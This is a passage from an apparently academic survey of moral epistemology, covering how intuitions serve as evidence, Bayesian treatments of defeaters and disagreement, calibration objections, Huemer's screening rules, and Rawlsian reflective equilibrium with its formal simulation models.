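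Allman and Woodward suggest that we treat an intuition as an alarm bell. When people saw the photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, many felt disgust and outrage. That reaction was a good reason to look for what might be wrong with the treatment, though not proof that it was wrong, and the cruelty and humiliation were easy to find. If we can't find anything at first, Allman and Woodward advise us to look harder before dismissing the intuition, since people who reason deliberately about complicated problems tend to overlook things. This works well when we have missed a fact. In Transplant, everybody already knows that the young man will die and that he has refused. People disagree about how much these facts matter compared with five lives, and looking at the case more closely is unlikely to settle that.

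People can also learn from outcomes how to approach moral questions in general. The psychologists Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder published experiments in 2025 in which people faced a series of realistic dilemmas where a moral rule recommended one choice and weighing costs and benefits recommended another. People saw how their choice turned out before they faced the next dilemma, and they came to rely more on whichever approach led to better outcomes. Many seemed to be learning which way of deciding works, rather than which particular acts to avoid, and what they learned also affected their choices about donating money.

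This suggests that people's moral habits respond to evidence about consequences, which is encouraging. But the experimenters decided which outcomes people would see, and in everyday life people also see only some of the outcomes of their actions. A doctor who tells a dying patient that he will recover sees his relief, but she may never find out what he would have done with his last few months if she had told him the truth.

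## How much an intuition should count for or against a theory

A moral intuition gives some support to a verdict about a case if it is right more often than chance, even though the experience behind it may have been patchy. Similarly, a witness who has been wrong before can still give a jury some reason to think that the defendant was at the scene, and the jury can consider that reason without convicting anyone on it. How much an intuition should count against a theory depends on how reliable it is and what the rest of our evidence favours.

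### Losing support

Suppose it seems to you that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley. Thomson later argued that he may not, using a case in which the bystander could turn the trolley onto himself instead. If you find the premises of her argument plausible, it gives you a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that your verdict on Switch is false.

Suppose it seems to you that Julie and Mark did wrong, and you then get good evidence that your reaction is a product of cultural or biological programming. That evidence takes away a reason to think that incest is wrong without giving you a reason to think that it is permissible. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) uses the intuition about incest to show how this kind of evidence, called an undercutting defeater, works.

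Huemer thinks rebutting and undercutting defeaters need different premises. He accepts that no moral conclusion follows from nonmoral facts alone, so a rebutting defeater has to draw on other moral intuitions, as Thomson's does. But psychology or history can supply an undercutting defeater. If he is right, we can criticise an intuition without relying on other intuitions that are just as doubtful.

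New information can also defeat a defeater. If someone tells you that red lights are shining on a wall that looks red, you should stop trusting your eyes, but you can trust them again once you learn that the lights are off. Bedke describes a dispute about whether we can regain trust in moral intuitions in the same way. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that once we know how often partiality and emotion distort moral judgments, we need independent confirmation before relying on an intuition, so our belief then rests on an inference. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow reply that learning that the distortions do not affect a particular intuition can be enough for it to support the belief by itself again.

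### Putting numbers on an intuition

Bayes's theorem tells us how far to change our confidence when we get new evidence. Suppose that an act seems wrong to you 80% of the time when it is wrong and 30% of the time when it is not. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the intuition favours the act's being wrong, is

0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7

If you began by thinking the act as likely to be wrong as not, your prior probability was 0.5. Once it seems wrong to you, the probability should be

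(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

So the intuition is useful evidence, but you should still think there is more than a one in four chance that the act is fine. If you had started with a probability of 0.1 that the act is wrong, the same intuition would have raised it only to about 0.23.

Defeaters fit into this Bayesian model. Suppose you learn that the act would have seemed wrong to you 80% of the time even if it was fine. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 and your credence that the act is wrong returns to 0.5, which is what an undercutting defeater should do. A rebutting defeater adds evidence that the act is fine and can take your credence below 0.5.

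Now suppose that the act also seems wrong to two friends, who are as reliable as you and reached their verdicts independently. You can multiply the three ratios:

2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67 ≈ 19

Odds of 19 to 1 are a probability of about 0.95. But if all three of you picked up the reaction from the same schoolteacher, so that either all of you would have had it or none would, your friends' reactions add nothing and your probability should stay at 0.73. Most real agreement is probably somewhere in between. If there is an even chance that the three reactions have one source and an even chance that they are independent, the probability is about 0.80.

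In an example from Huemer, agreement is very strong evidence even though most witnesses are wrong. A detective separately interviews six people who saw a getaway car. Two give the licence number X78 41A, and the other four each give a different number. The detective can be fairly sure that the two are right, because they are very unlikely to have given the same wrong number by chance. Similarly, Huemer argues, even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might be able to identify them because they would fit together and the others would not.

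Agreement is less reassuring when it concerns a verdict on a single case. Two people guessing a licence number would rarely give the same one, but two people tossing coins to decide whether an act is wrong would agree half the time. Huemer's argument works better for a large and varied set of intuitions that fit a single explanation. Even then, people who share an upbringing can share a whole outlook, which may be very coherent.

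The calculation also assumes that an act can be wrong whether or not it seems wrong to anyone. Huemer believes there are moral facts of this kind. Without them, it makes no sense to ask how often wrong acts seem wrong. Someone who thinks that moral judgments only express attitudes might instead ask how often her first reaction matches what she would think after full reflection. The numbers would then measure how well her intuitions predict her own later views.

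### Fitting the errors

Testing a theory against many intuitions is more complicated, because some of them are probably wrong and we don't know which. In a dissertation on the importance of the far future, Beckstead (2013) compares this to fitting a curve to noisy data. A scientist can always find a wiggly curve that passes through every data point, but it will usually predict badly because many of its bends follow errors in the measurements. A straight line drawn without looking at the points will be no better. She has to compromise, and the more error she expects, the more she should rely on what she found plausible before she took the measurements. She could reject any curve that missed a point if she knew the measurements were exact, and she would have to ignore them if her instrument gave the same reading whatever it measured.

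In a moral example, you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and are considering which reasons would justify missing it. The strict rule is never to break a promise. The harm rule is that you may break a promise only to prevent something much worse than your friend's disappointment. The amended rule is the same as the harm rule, except that you may not break a promise in order to help someone rude.

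| Reason for missing lunch | How it seems | Strict rule | Harm rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving an injured cyclist to hospital | fine | wrong | fine | fine |
| Searching for a lost toddler | fine | wrong | fine | fine |
| Helping a neighbour whose kitchen is flooding | fine | wrong | fine | fine |
| Finishing a crossword | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Watching a film at home | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
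| Fetching insulin for a rude tourist | wrong | wrong | fine | wrong |

The amended rule matches all six verdicts, the harm rule matches five and the strict rule matches three. But the amended rule also implies that you should go to lunch rather than help a rude man having a heart attack. In adding the exception, you seem to have turned your annoyance with the tourist into a moral principle.

Ignoring the verdicts would be no better, because you can't choose between the rules by simplicity alone. The strict rule is simple, but so is the rule that you may break any promise you like, which also matches three verdicts.

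If each verdict has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, the verdicts are 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely under the amended rule, which matches one more of them than the harm rule does. The harm rule is still more plausible overall if you found it more than four times as plausible before considering the verdicts. You may well have, since it is hard to see why a person's manners should decide whether she gets her insulin. If verdicts were right only 60% of the time, the harm rule would need to start out only 1.5 times as plausible. If they were right 99% of the time, it would need to start out 99 times as plausible, and it would probably be worth looking for a reason why rudeness matters.

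### Many cases with one mistake

Imagining twenty rude strangers in various kinds of trouble may not settle the matter, because your dislike of rude people could easily make it seem wrong to miss lunch for any of them. The amended rule would gain a factor of 4²⁰, or about a trillion, only if the errors in those twenty verdicts were independent. Beckstead compares two compasses. The first wobbles equally to either side of north, so you can find north by watching it for long enough. The second wobbles around a single reading taken from the first. That reading gives you some idea of where north is, but watching the second compass for a year won't tell you much more.

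Beckstead has seen philosophers reject the doctrine of double effect mainly because of the looping track case, and reject hedonism mainly because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any pleasant experiences they liked without their really doing anything. More versions of either case are easy to invent, but they add almost no evidence against the theory if one mistake explains our reactions to all of them. Beckstead thinks several different kinds of counterexample count much more strongly against a theory than many versions of one.

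Beckstead's best evidence that moral errors are often shared is historical. Whole societies approved of slavery and the subjection of women, and a slaveholder could have considered any number of similar cases without discovering his mistake. People were often very confident of these judgments, and Beckstead infers that we probably make similar mistakes with just as much confidence. He also cites an experiment in which people preferred a programme that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. They seem to have been attending to the proportion saved, a mistake that nearly anyone might make. One could object that if morality is only a matter of what people would prefer under ideal conditions, past societies may not have been so wrong by their own standards. Beckstead replies that such a view is less plausible if it cannot make sense of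 serious moral error in the past.

Some philosophers say that a theory can be no more plausible than its least plausible implication. If a theory implies that an act is fine, the theory cannot be more probable than the claim that the act is fine. But it doesn't follow that an intuition which is right 60% of the time limits our confidence in the theory to 40%. Suppose there are only two candidate theories, T and R, which are equally plausible at first, and that our intuitions about cases are independent and right 60% of the time:

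- In one case, the intuition favours R by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1. The probability of T falls from 0.5 to 0.4.
- In five other cases where the theories disagree, the intuitions favour T, each by 1.5 to 1.
- Overall, T is ahead by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, so its probability is about 0.84.

The probability that the original counterexample was correct has fallen to about 0.16. The other cases gave us more evidence about it than the intuition did.

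Beckstead thinks that some counterexamples are enough to reject a theory. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing. In a case from Derek Parfit, some people suffer terribly in Hell One, and Hell Two adds many more people who suffer slightly less. If Hell One contains ten people at −100 and Hell Two adds ninety people at −90, the average rises from −100 to −91, so the theory ranks Hell Two as better. Nobody who liked the theory meant to accept this ranking. They had probably been thinking about happy people, and almost everyone is sure that adding people with dreadful lives makes things worse. A counterexample with all these features suggests that we had not understood what we were accepting.

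Beckstead suggests that people who learn that moral error is more widespread than they thought might move some way towards simpler theories, perhaps even act consequentialism, on which the right act is always the one with the best consequences. This seems too quick. He admits that some philosophers doubt that simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics. He also says that our judgments about both general principles and cases are less reliable than most people believe. If so, our sense that a simple principle is right deserves less trust too, and perhaps we should become less sure of every theory.

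### Checking the instrument

These calculations need a figure for how reliable moral intuitions are, and nobody has one. We find out how reliable a thermometer is by comparing it with something else. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, argued that philosophers can't do the same for their intuitions. When people asked whether the mountains that Galileo saw on the moon were flaws in his telescope, the right response was to point it at objects whose size and shape they already knew. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, explains why Cummins thought there was no equivalent in philosophy. Applied to ethics, the argument goes roughly as follows:

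1. We should trust a source of evidence only if we can check it against something else.
2. Other people's moral intuitions are no use as a check, because nobody has checked those either. There is also no point in using cases on which everyone already agrees.
3. So we would need some other access to the moral facts, presumably a well-supported theory.
4. If we had such a theory, we could use it to answer our moral questions and would not need intuitions.
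5. So we can check our intuitions only when we don't need them.

Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail this test. An eye specialist who checks your vision with a chart relies on her own eyes, and whoever checked hers relied on his. Even the people who tested the telescope on familiar objects had learned about those objects by looking at them. If we may still trust our eyes, the demand for a check that relies on nothing unchecked must be too strict.

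We can check sight against touch and hearing, though Irikefe points out that nobody has independently certified those senses either. Still, when sight and touch agree, we have reason to trust both, because they work so differently that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Ethics has something a little like this. Our reactions to cases, our attraction to general principles and the testimony of people in very different positions all support the view that cruelty is bad. But these sources are less independent than sight and touch, since one upbringing can shape both a person's reactions and her principles.

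Step 4 also seems doubtful, because we could use a partial theory as a check without being able to answer every moral question. Irikefe reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that people could calibrate the telescope on towers but not on lunar craters, so they had to extrapolate. We might similarly trust someone's intuitions about a hard case because she judges easy ones well. Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues think some "extrapolative calibration" of this kind is possible, but that philosophers don't yet have a good way to do it. Irikefe is more optimistic. Galileo's critics used the difference between towers and craters against him, and ordinary cruelty probably differs at least as much from Footbridge.

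The philosopher Avner Baz complains that mistakes about imagined cases have no practical consequences, and that the worst that can happen is "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". Irikefe replies by citing an experiment by Guy Kahane and colleagues, in which people who were readier to sacrifice one person in cases like Footbridge also judged everyday business misconduct more leniently. This shows some connection between imagined cases and ordinary life, but the correlations were only about 0.25 to 0.31. They are also correlations between moral judgments, and don't show which judgments are correct.

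We can find out that intuitions are unreliable without knowing any moral facts. Suppose you give someone pairs of descriptions of the same acts, and in a third of the pairs she calls the act wrong under one description and fine under the other. One verdict in each of those pairs must be false, so at least a sixth of all her verdicts are false. However, a perfectly consistent person could still be wrong about everything, so passing the test proves much less than failing it.

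Cummins accepts that in science, confidence in a theory and confidence in the observations depend on each other. When a theory persuasively explains which readings are noise, we trust the remaining data more. Philosophers who adjust judgments and principles to one another hope to do something similar. But Fanselow (2011) objects that this method doesn't explain why intuitions are credible enough to help us choose between theories. Phenomenal conservatism offers an answer to whether intuitions count at all, but it doesn't help us decide whether the 80% in our calculation should have been 60%.

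### When other people disagree

Sidgwick proposed some tests that we can use even if we don't know how reliable intuitions are. As Bedke reports, he thought that a claim which seems self-evident is as certain as it can be if it meets four conditions:

- It is clear and precise.
- It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
- It is consistent with the other claims that seem self-evident.
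- Other people, or at least experts, do not deny it.

The claim that we ought to keep our promises seems obvious until we ask whether it covers a promise we were forced to make, or one to a person who has since died. Sidgwick settled on more abstract principles, such as that each person's good is as important as anyone else's and that we are rationally bound to aim at the general good. But many experts deny that we must always aim at the general good, so that principle does poorly on the last test. He offered the tests as a way to reach the highest certainty available, so when a claim fails one, we should be less confident in it but need not give it up.

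How much less confident depends partly on who disagrees. Go back to the act that seems wrong to you, and suppose that it does not seem wrong to a friend who is just as reliable. There is a 20% chance of this if the act is wrong and a 70% chance if it is not. Putting both reactions together, the probability that the act is wrong is

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.16 / 0.37 ≈ 0.43

Her reaction slightly outweighs yours, because with these numbers people are more likely to condemn an innocent act than to fail to condemn a wrong one. If her reactions were unrelated to whether acts are wrong, you should have ignored her and stayed at 0.73.

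Sinnott-Armstrong compares having an intuition that others don't share to reading one thermometer from a box of a hundred that you know includes some unreliable ones. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because you don't always have to stop trusting your own eyes when other people report that something looks different to them. He also mentions the suggestion that when someone doesn't share your intuition, this is some evidence that they are a worse judge than you. That may be reasonable when the other person sees nothing wrong with torture. But a person who always reasons this way will never learn from disagreement, and someone who abhors interracial marriage could dismiss all their critics in the same way.

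Many moral disagreements have sources other than conflicting intuitions. Two people may disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. A utilitarian may share everyone else's intuition that the operation in Transplant is wrong, but reject it because she finds her theory more convincing. It would be a mistake to count her as someone to whom the operation seems fine.

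### Huemer's revisions

People often expect philosophers who rely on intuition to defend common-sense morality. Huemer thinks they should be ready to reject a good deal of it, because many common intuitions are just what we would expect bias to produce. He proposes four rules for screening them:

- Look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and don't put great weight on any one of them.
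- Avoid intuitions that are not widely shared, that are specific to your own culture, or that favour its practices over those of other societies.
- Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour which would help people to have and raise offspring, especially if they don't fit with your other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favour yourself.

These rules would exclude the villager's intuition about interracial marriage, which is a considerable advantage over just asking how strongly he feels it. But they might also wrongly exclude our intuition that slavery is wrong. Huemer notes that many cultures have accepted slavery, so the intuition could look like one that favours our own society's practices over those of others. A defender of the rules could say that the intuition fits with many other intuitions. She could also ask whose intuitions we should count, since slaves were members of slaveholding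 societies too, and presumably many of them thought they were being wronged.

Huemer also argues that intuitions at different levels of generality are prone to different errors. Concrete intuitions about cases, such as Switch, often involve strong feelings and are more likely to reflect evolution or culture. Abstract intuitions are less exposed to these influences but are prone to overgeneralization, because we tend to test a general claim only against typical examples. For instance, the claim that an effect would not have happened without its cause sounds right, but it fails when two assassins shoot at the same man and one bullet kills him just before the other would have. The first shot caused his death, yet he would have died without it. Huemer thinks mid-level intuitions, such as that adultery is wrong, are prone to both kinds of error.

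He most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, which limit the form a moral theory can take but do not specify what is good or bad. One is that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. It is hard to see how emotion or custom could have biased us towards these intuitions, so they are reasonable candidates for reliable ones. But they cannot take us very far by themselves, because a theory on which only pain is good could satisfy them.

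Formal intuitions may also overgeneralize. Suppose a doctor has two drugs, either of which will kill a patient if given alone, but which will cure him if given together. It seems wrong to give him the first and wrong to give him the second, but right to give him both. Huemer could answer that giving the first is not wrong if the second will follow. That might save the principle, but we needed a case to see that the principle might be false.

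Similarly, people may be calm about an abstract principle because they haven't noticed what it implies. Huemer contrasts the principle that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it with the claim that killing deformed infants is acceptable. The principle arouses much less emotion. But if newborn babies cannot desire to go on living, the principle implies that they have no right to life, and someone who learns this may reasonably like it less.

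### Firm judgments about cases

Some philosophers think that we can be more certain of a judgment about a case than of any principle that conflicts with it. Huemer quotes Ross's view that the plain man's main moral convictions are "knowledge from the start", which it is not for philosophy to prove or disprove. If a principle implied that it was fine to torture a particular child for fun, most of us would reject the principle before we knew what was wrong with the argument for it. Even Huemer finds it implausible that nobody knows whether the serial killer Ted Bundy's murders were wrong.

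In a Bayesian model, one firm judgment about a case can outweigh strong confidence in a principle. Suppose an act seems clearly wrong, and that acts seem this clearly wrong 99% of the time when they are wrong and 0.1% of the time when they are not, a likelihood ratio of 990. That judgment would lower your confidence in a principle that permits the act from 90% to less than 1%, assuming the act is wrong if the principle is false. People who trust firm case judgments and people who prefer principles can therefore agree about how evidence works while disagreeing about how often such judgments are mistaken.

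Firmness alone cannot settle that, because the villager is firm too. The judgment about torture has much more in its favour, since people from very different societies share it, it does not flatter those who make it, and nearly every moral theory can explain it. Transplant falls in between. Most people are sure of their verdict, and it does not obviously favour their own group, but the case depends on a surgeon who never fails and a secret that never gets out, and few people have experience of either. Utilitarians have also known about the case for decades, so it no longer surprises them as Hell Two might surprise a new average utilitarian. The verdict is still strong evidence against the principle of saving the most lives, but a person with good independent reasons for the principle need not abandon it because of Transplant alone.

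## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting judgments and principles to each other

When a moral principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, a person has to decide which to change, usually without the numbers needed to calculate an answer. Most moral philosophers revise whichever they find less convincing, check the result against further cases and arguments, and continue until their principles and judgments agree, a state they call reflective equilibrium. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes the search for this state as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, though far more philosophers use it than explicitly endorse it.

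### From induction to justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He was writing about induction, which is reasoning from what we have observed to what we have not. He thought we justify a particular inference by showing that it follows a good rule, and justify the rule by showing that it produces inferences we accept. We amend a rule if it produces an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. For example, a gambler who has seen red come up five times in a row may feel sure that black is due. But he also accepts that earlier spins of a roulette wheel don't affect later ones, and denying this would undermine many other inferences he wants to keep, so he should give up the belief that black is due.

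Rawls had already proposed something similar for ethics in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). He began with the judgments of competent people, who are of ordinary intelligence, well informed, open to reason and able to sympathise with others. He counted only their judgments about real conflicts of interest, and only when they had nothing to gain, had looked into the facts and felt certain. They also had to reach their verdicts without consciously applying a moral principle, which made these judgments much closer to intuitions than the considered judgments of his later work. The philosopher then had to find principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts. Rawls allowed that good principles might convince us that a few of the verdicts were mistaken.

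In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and asked readers to consult their own judgments. His tests for a considered judgment include being informed, calm and without a personal stake. Knight summarises these tests as the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. Rawls also excluded hesitant judgments. The judgments that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust pass. Rawls called such convictions "provisional fixed points", which we test principles against but might still have to revise.

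The confidence test is the most questionable of these. Joseph Raz objected that although we will probably end up rejecting judgments we have little confidence in, that is no reason to exclude them at the start. Knight gives the example of someone on the far right who feels a slight, uncertain attraction to equality. If he has to leave out every hesitant judgment, he will leave out the ones most likely to improve his views. It seems better to include hesitant judgments and give them less weight.

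In "The Independence of Moral Theory" (1974), Rawls pointed out that we have considered judgments at every level of generality, so the method draws on our conviction that a general principle is right as well as our judgments about cases. He also described the search for equilibrium as a kind of psychology that does not presuppose objective moral truths. Philosophers could therefore compare moral outlooks before settling whether any of them is true.

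### One example through several rounds

Suppose that Maya starts with the principle that one ought always to do whatever saves the most lives. She also judges that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley and that the surgeon in Transplant may not operate. She might proceed as follows:

1. Her principle fits her verdict on Switch but requires the surgeon to operate. She is surer about the surgeon than about the principle, so she changes the principle.
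2. She tries "save the most lives, but never kill anyone to do it". This forbids the surgeon to operate, but it also forbids the bystander to turn the trolley. She is still fairly sure that he may, so she changes the principle again.
3. She tries the consent principle, on which you may do whatever saves the most lives, except that you may never use people's bodies without their consent. This fits both verdicts. It also forbids pushing the man in Footbridge, a case she had not considered before, and that seems right to her.
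4. She then considers the looping track, where only the workman's body will stop the trolley. Turning the trolley seems fine to her, but the consent principle forbids it. She is less sure about this case than about the others, and suspects that it seems fine only because it looks so much like Switch. She keeps the principle and decides that turning the trolley here is wrong.

Maya's principle now agrees with all four of her verdicts. At the fourth step, Thomson kept the verdict and gave up the idea that the wrong lies in using people. Either change restores agreement, so Maya has to consider what else would follow from each. If she gives up the consent principle, she will need another explanation of why the surgeon may not operate and why the man on the bridge must not be pushed to his death.

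### Making the equilibrium wide

Maya's equilibrium is narrow, because she has only looked for a principle that fits her own judgments with minor corrections. She might only have tidied up her existing opinions. To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she would also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her relevant beliefs about people and the world.

She would then have to consider Greene's argument that our aversion to pushing people comes from experience of ordinary violence, which is nothing like Footbridge. She might also imagine the six people agreeing on a policy before they knew who would be on the bridge. They would then have reason to choose pushing. (Rawls used a similar device, the original position, to choose principles for society's main institutions.) But she may also believe that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss, because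 each has only their own life to live, and this belief supports her principle. After weighing all this, she might keep the principle, restrict it, or even conclude that the surgeon may operate.

Ideally she would consider every principle her judgments might plausibly fit, along with all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. He compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals and claimed only that this brought him closer to the ideal. So anyone who reaches an equilibrium in practice may later meet an argument that upsets it.

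Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the wide version, added what philosophers call the independence constraint. Background theories should support a principle on grounds that are to some degree independent of the judgments the principle already fits. Knight illustrates the problem with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off.
2. This conviction supports a principle of justice that says the same.
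3. He claims further support for the principle from two theories. One is that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and the other is that nobody is responsible for their choices.
4. But he believes that nobody is responsible for their choices only because he is convinced that nobody should be very badly off.

His theory about responsibility gives his principle no new support, because it rests on the conviction he started with. It might have given some if he had come to it by studying the brain.

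Maya has to check her belief about losses and gains in the same way. If she holds it only because of Transplant, it can't give the consent principle extra support. But she may also hold it because she thinks it reasonable to endure a painful treatment to spare herself worse pain later, and unreasonable to make a stranger endure it for her. She didn't use that judgment to reach the principle, but it isn't completely independent, since the stranger hasn't consented either.

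Daniels wanted the constraint partly because a principle can fit our judgments by accident. Suppose Maya had considered only Switch, Transplant and Footbridge. The principle "never lay hands on the person who will die" fits all three verdicts, but it would let her drop the man off the bridge through a trapdoor. Michael DePaul suggested that we could discover such accidents just by considering enough cases, and the trapdoor case would expose this one. But if one mistake affects our reactions to all the cases, considering more cases won't help. A background theory about why touching might matter, or why it doesn't, could then provide evidence that the cases can't. So it seems sensible to use both checks, as Margaret Holmgren recommended.

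### Scoring the trade-offs

Philosophers usually describe the method without explaining how much simplicity is worth how much fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model that has to answer this. It starts with a fixed list of sentences and their negations, and fixed logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which are its principles. The model gives her three scores:

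- Account measures how well her theory matches her commitments. She gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she has not accepted.
- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- Faithfulness measures how far she has kept her initial commitments. She gets a penalty of 1 for each one that she drops or reverses, and none for adding new ones.

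If a topic has N sentences, not counting their negations, and the penalties add up to D, the score for account or faithfulness is 1 − (D/N)². A theory with p principles that implies m sentences, counting the principles themselves, has a systematicity of 1 − ((p − 1)/m)². The overall score is

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights, written α, cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

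In one of the paper's examples there are seven sentences, which are just labels without any content. Maya's consent principle, the principle that you must always do whatever saves the most lives, and the five claims below have the same logical relations as those labels:

| Claim | Consent principle | Must save the most lives |
|---|---|---|
| You may not take a sleeping stranger's blood for an experiment that will save nobody | implies it | leaves it open |
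| The surgeon in Transplant may not operate | implies it | contradicts it |
| The bystander in Switch may turn the trolley | implies it | implies it |
| You may push the man in Footbridge | contradicts it | implies it |
| You must give your savings to famine relief if that will save the most lives | leaves it open | implies it |

Suppose that Maya initially denies that you may push the man and accepts the other four claims. The consent principle accounts for everything except the claim about her savings, because it concerns what you may do and not what you must do. If she adopts the principle and accepts everything it implies, she has three main options:

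- She can give up the claim about her savings. Her faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)² = 48/49.
- She can keep it without any principle to explain it. Her account falls to 48/49.
- She can add it to her theory as a second principle. The theory then has two principles and implies seven sentences, so its systematicity falls to 48/49.

Whichever she chooses, her other two scores are 1, so her total falls short of 1 by 1/49 of the lowered score's weight. Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. With these weights, her total is about 0.998 if she gives up the claim, 0.993 if she leaves it unexplained and 0.989 if she makes it a principle. So she should give up the claim, and the model does drop the corresponding sentence. If faithfulness had the largest weight, she should keep the claim.

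The model makes the trade-off clear, but the result is a little worrying. Maya has given up a demanding judgment about famine relief only because it did not fit with her other judgments, though nobody has offered an argument against it. The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, so it has no provisional fixed points. Beisbart and colleagues say that one could easily give firmer commitments more weight, but they left this out to keep the model simple.

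A simulated person reaches equilibrium by choosing the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeating until neither changes. Her score never falls, and the process always stops. But it may stop short of the best possible state, because she never changes her theory and her commitments at the same time. In 500 runs from random starting commitments on the seven-sentence example, 95% ended in a best state. In three quarters of those, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which is a full equilibrium in the paper's terms.

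All this concerns narrow equilibrium, although one can build background theories into the logical relations. The scoring rules are also open to dispute. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compared several variants of the model and found that the best choice depends on the context. One variant uses simple proportions instead of the original's squares. That would not change the order of Maya's options, but it could matter when the penalties are larger or fall under several headings.

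### Whether people reach the same equilibrium

Simulations with this model suggest that careful people will often disagree even after reaching equilibrium. In one large set, pairs of simulated people faced the same logical relations but started with different, randomly chosen commitments. Among the pairs in which each person could reach only one full equilibrium, the two reached the same one about a quarter of the time (648 of 2,444). The process still tended to bring people closer together.

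Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a simulation to test whether people who share a starting point also reach the same equilibrium. The simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a row of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how many features other cases may differ in. For instance, the features might be that an act kills someone, that he has not consented, that the act uses his body and that the killer touches him. Transplant has all four. A principle on which Transplant is wrong, along with any case that differs from it in at most one feature, also makes it wrong to drop a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, since only the touching is missing. It does not make it wrong to turn the trolley in Switch, which lacks two of the features.

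Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a simulated person can suppress the intuition, choose a different typical case, change the limit or postpone the case. When the ten began with different principles and had little else in common, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. They often diverged even when they all began with the same principle. The more intuitions they had, the more they diverged, because each conflict gave them another choice to make and earlier choices limited later ones. They converged well only when they also shared several other things, such as the order in which they met the cases, a ranking of which features mattered most, and a preferred way of resolving conflicts.

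However, these simulated people can never reopen a case once they have classified it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it probably also makes people less likely to reach the same one, since nobody can correct an early mistake. In Rawls's method, Maya can reconsider any of her verdicts at any time. The simulated people also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would help. So the study shows that people can follow a reasonable version of the method and still diverge, but it is weaker evidence about how much real people would diverge if they argued.

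Critics have long said that the method leads to relativism if it can justify conflicting views. T. M. Scanlon replied that when someone reaches a different equilibrium, we should find where our decisions diverged and ask whose was better. Maya and Thomson disagreed about the looping track, so they can discuss whether an extra bit of track could matter and whose principle better explains the other cases. If neither can find fault with the other, Scanlon thinks their views may be equally justified, and that saying so is no less objective than saying one is better.

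This is a fair answer to the charge of relativism, but it doesn't tell Maya what to think about the looping track. She could easily have resolved the conflict as Thomson did, and she might have if she had met the cases in a different order. If she realises this, she should not be very confident of her final verdict. But both routes lead to the conclusion that the surgeon may not operate in Transplant. When every reasonable route we can find leads to the same judgment, the existence of several equilibria is no reason to doubt it.

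### What an initial intuition is worth

If every belief needs support from another belief, it seems we can never finish justifying anything. Foundationalists answer that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs, while coherentists answer that beliefs can support one another. Knight reports that most philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium as coherentist, though some see it as a modest kind of foundationalism, in which the initial judgments have some support of their own but are open to revision.

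On the coherentist reading, Maya's verdict on Transplant has no support until she connects it with her other beliefs, including principles, other verdicts, and beliefs about when people judge such matters well. On the modest foundationalist reading, the verdict starts with some support, which the rest of the process can increase or take away. This reading fits well with phenomenal conservatism.

The two readings differ most over isolated judgments, such as Maya's claim about her savings. If support comes only from coherence, she loses nothing by dropping a claim that fits with nothing else. If the claim had some support to begin with, she needs a reason to drop it, and getting a tidier theory is at best a weak reason.

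A purely coherentist reading has trouble explaining why agreement among our judgments should make them more likely to be true. In Huemer's example, two witnesses report the same licence number for a getaway car. The match is strong evidence because the witnesses were at least trying to report what they saw. If they had drawn their numbers out of a hat, it would be only a coincidence. Coherentists can reply that our judgments must also fit with our beliefs about how reliable those judgments are. But those beliefs help only if they have some support besides fitting with the rest, so the modest foundationalist reading seems more plausible.

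Even on that reading, we still have to decide whether judgments about cases should start with as much support as judgments about principles. Galan Tames (2018), in *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*, argues that they should, other things being equal:

1. We should give a judgment some credence if it seems plausible to us.
2. Judgments about cases and judgments about principles can seem equally plausible.
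3. At the outset, we have no reason to think that intuitions about cases are systematically unreliable.
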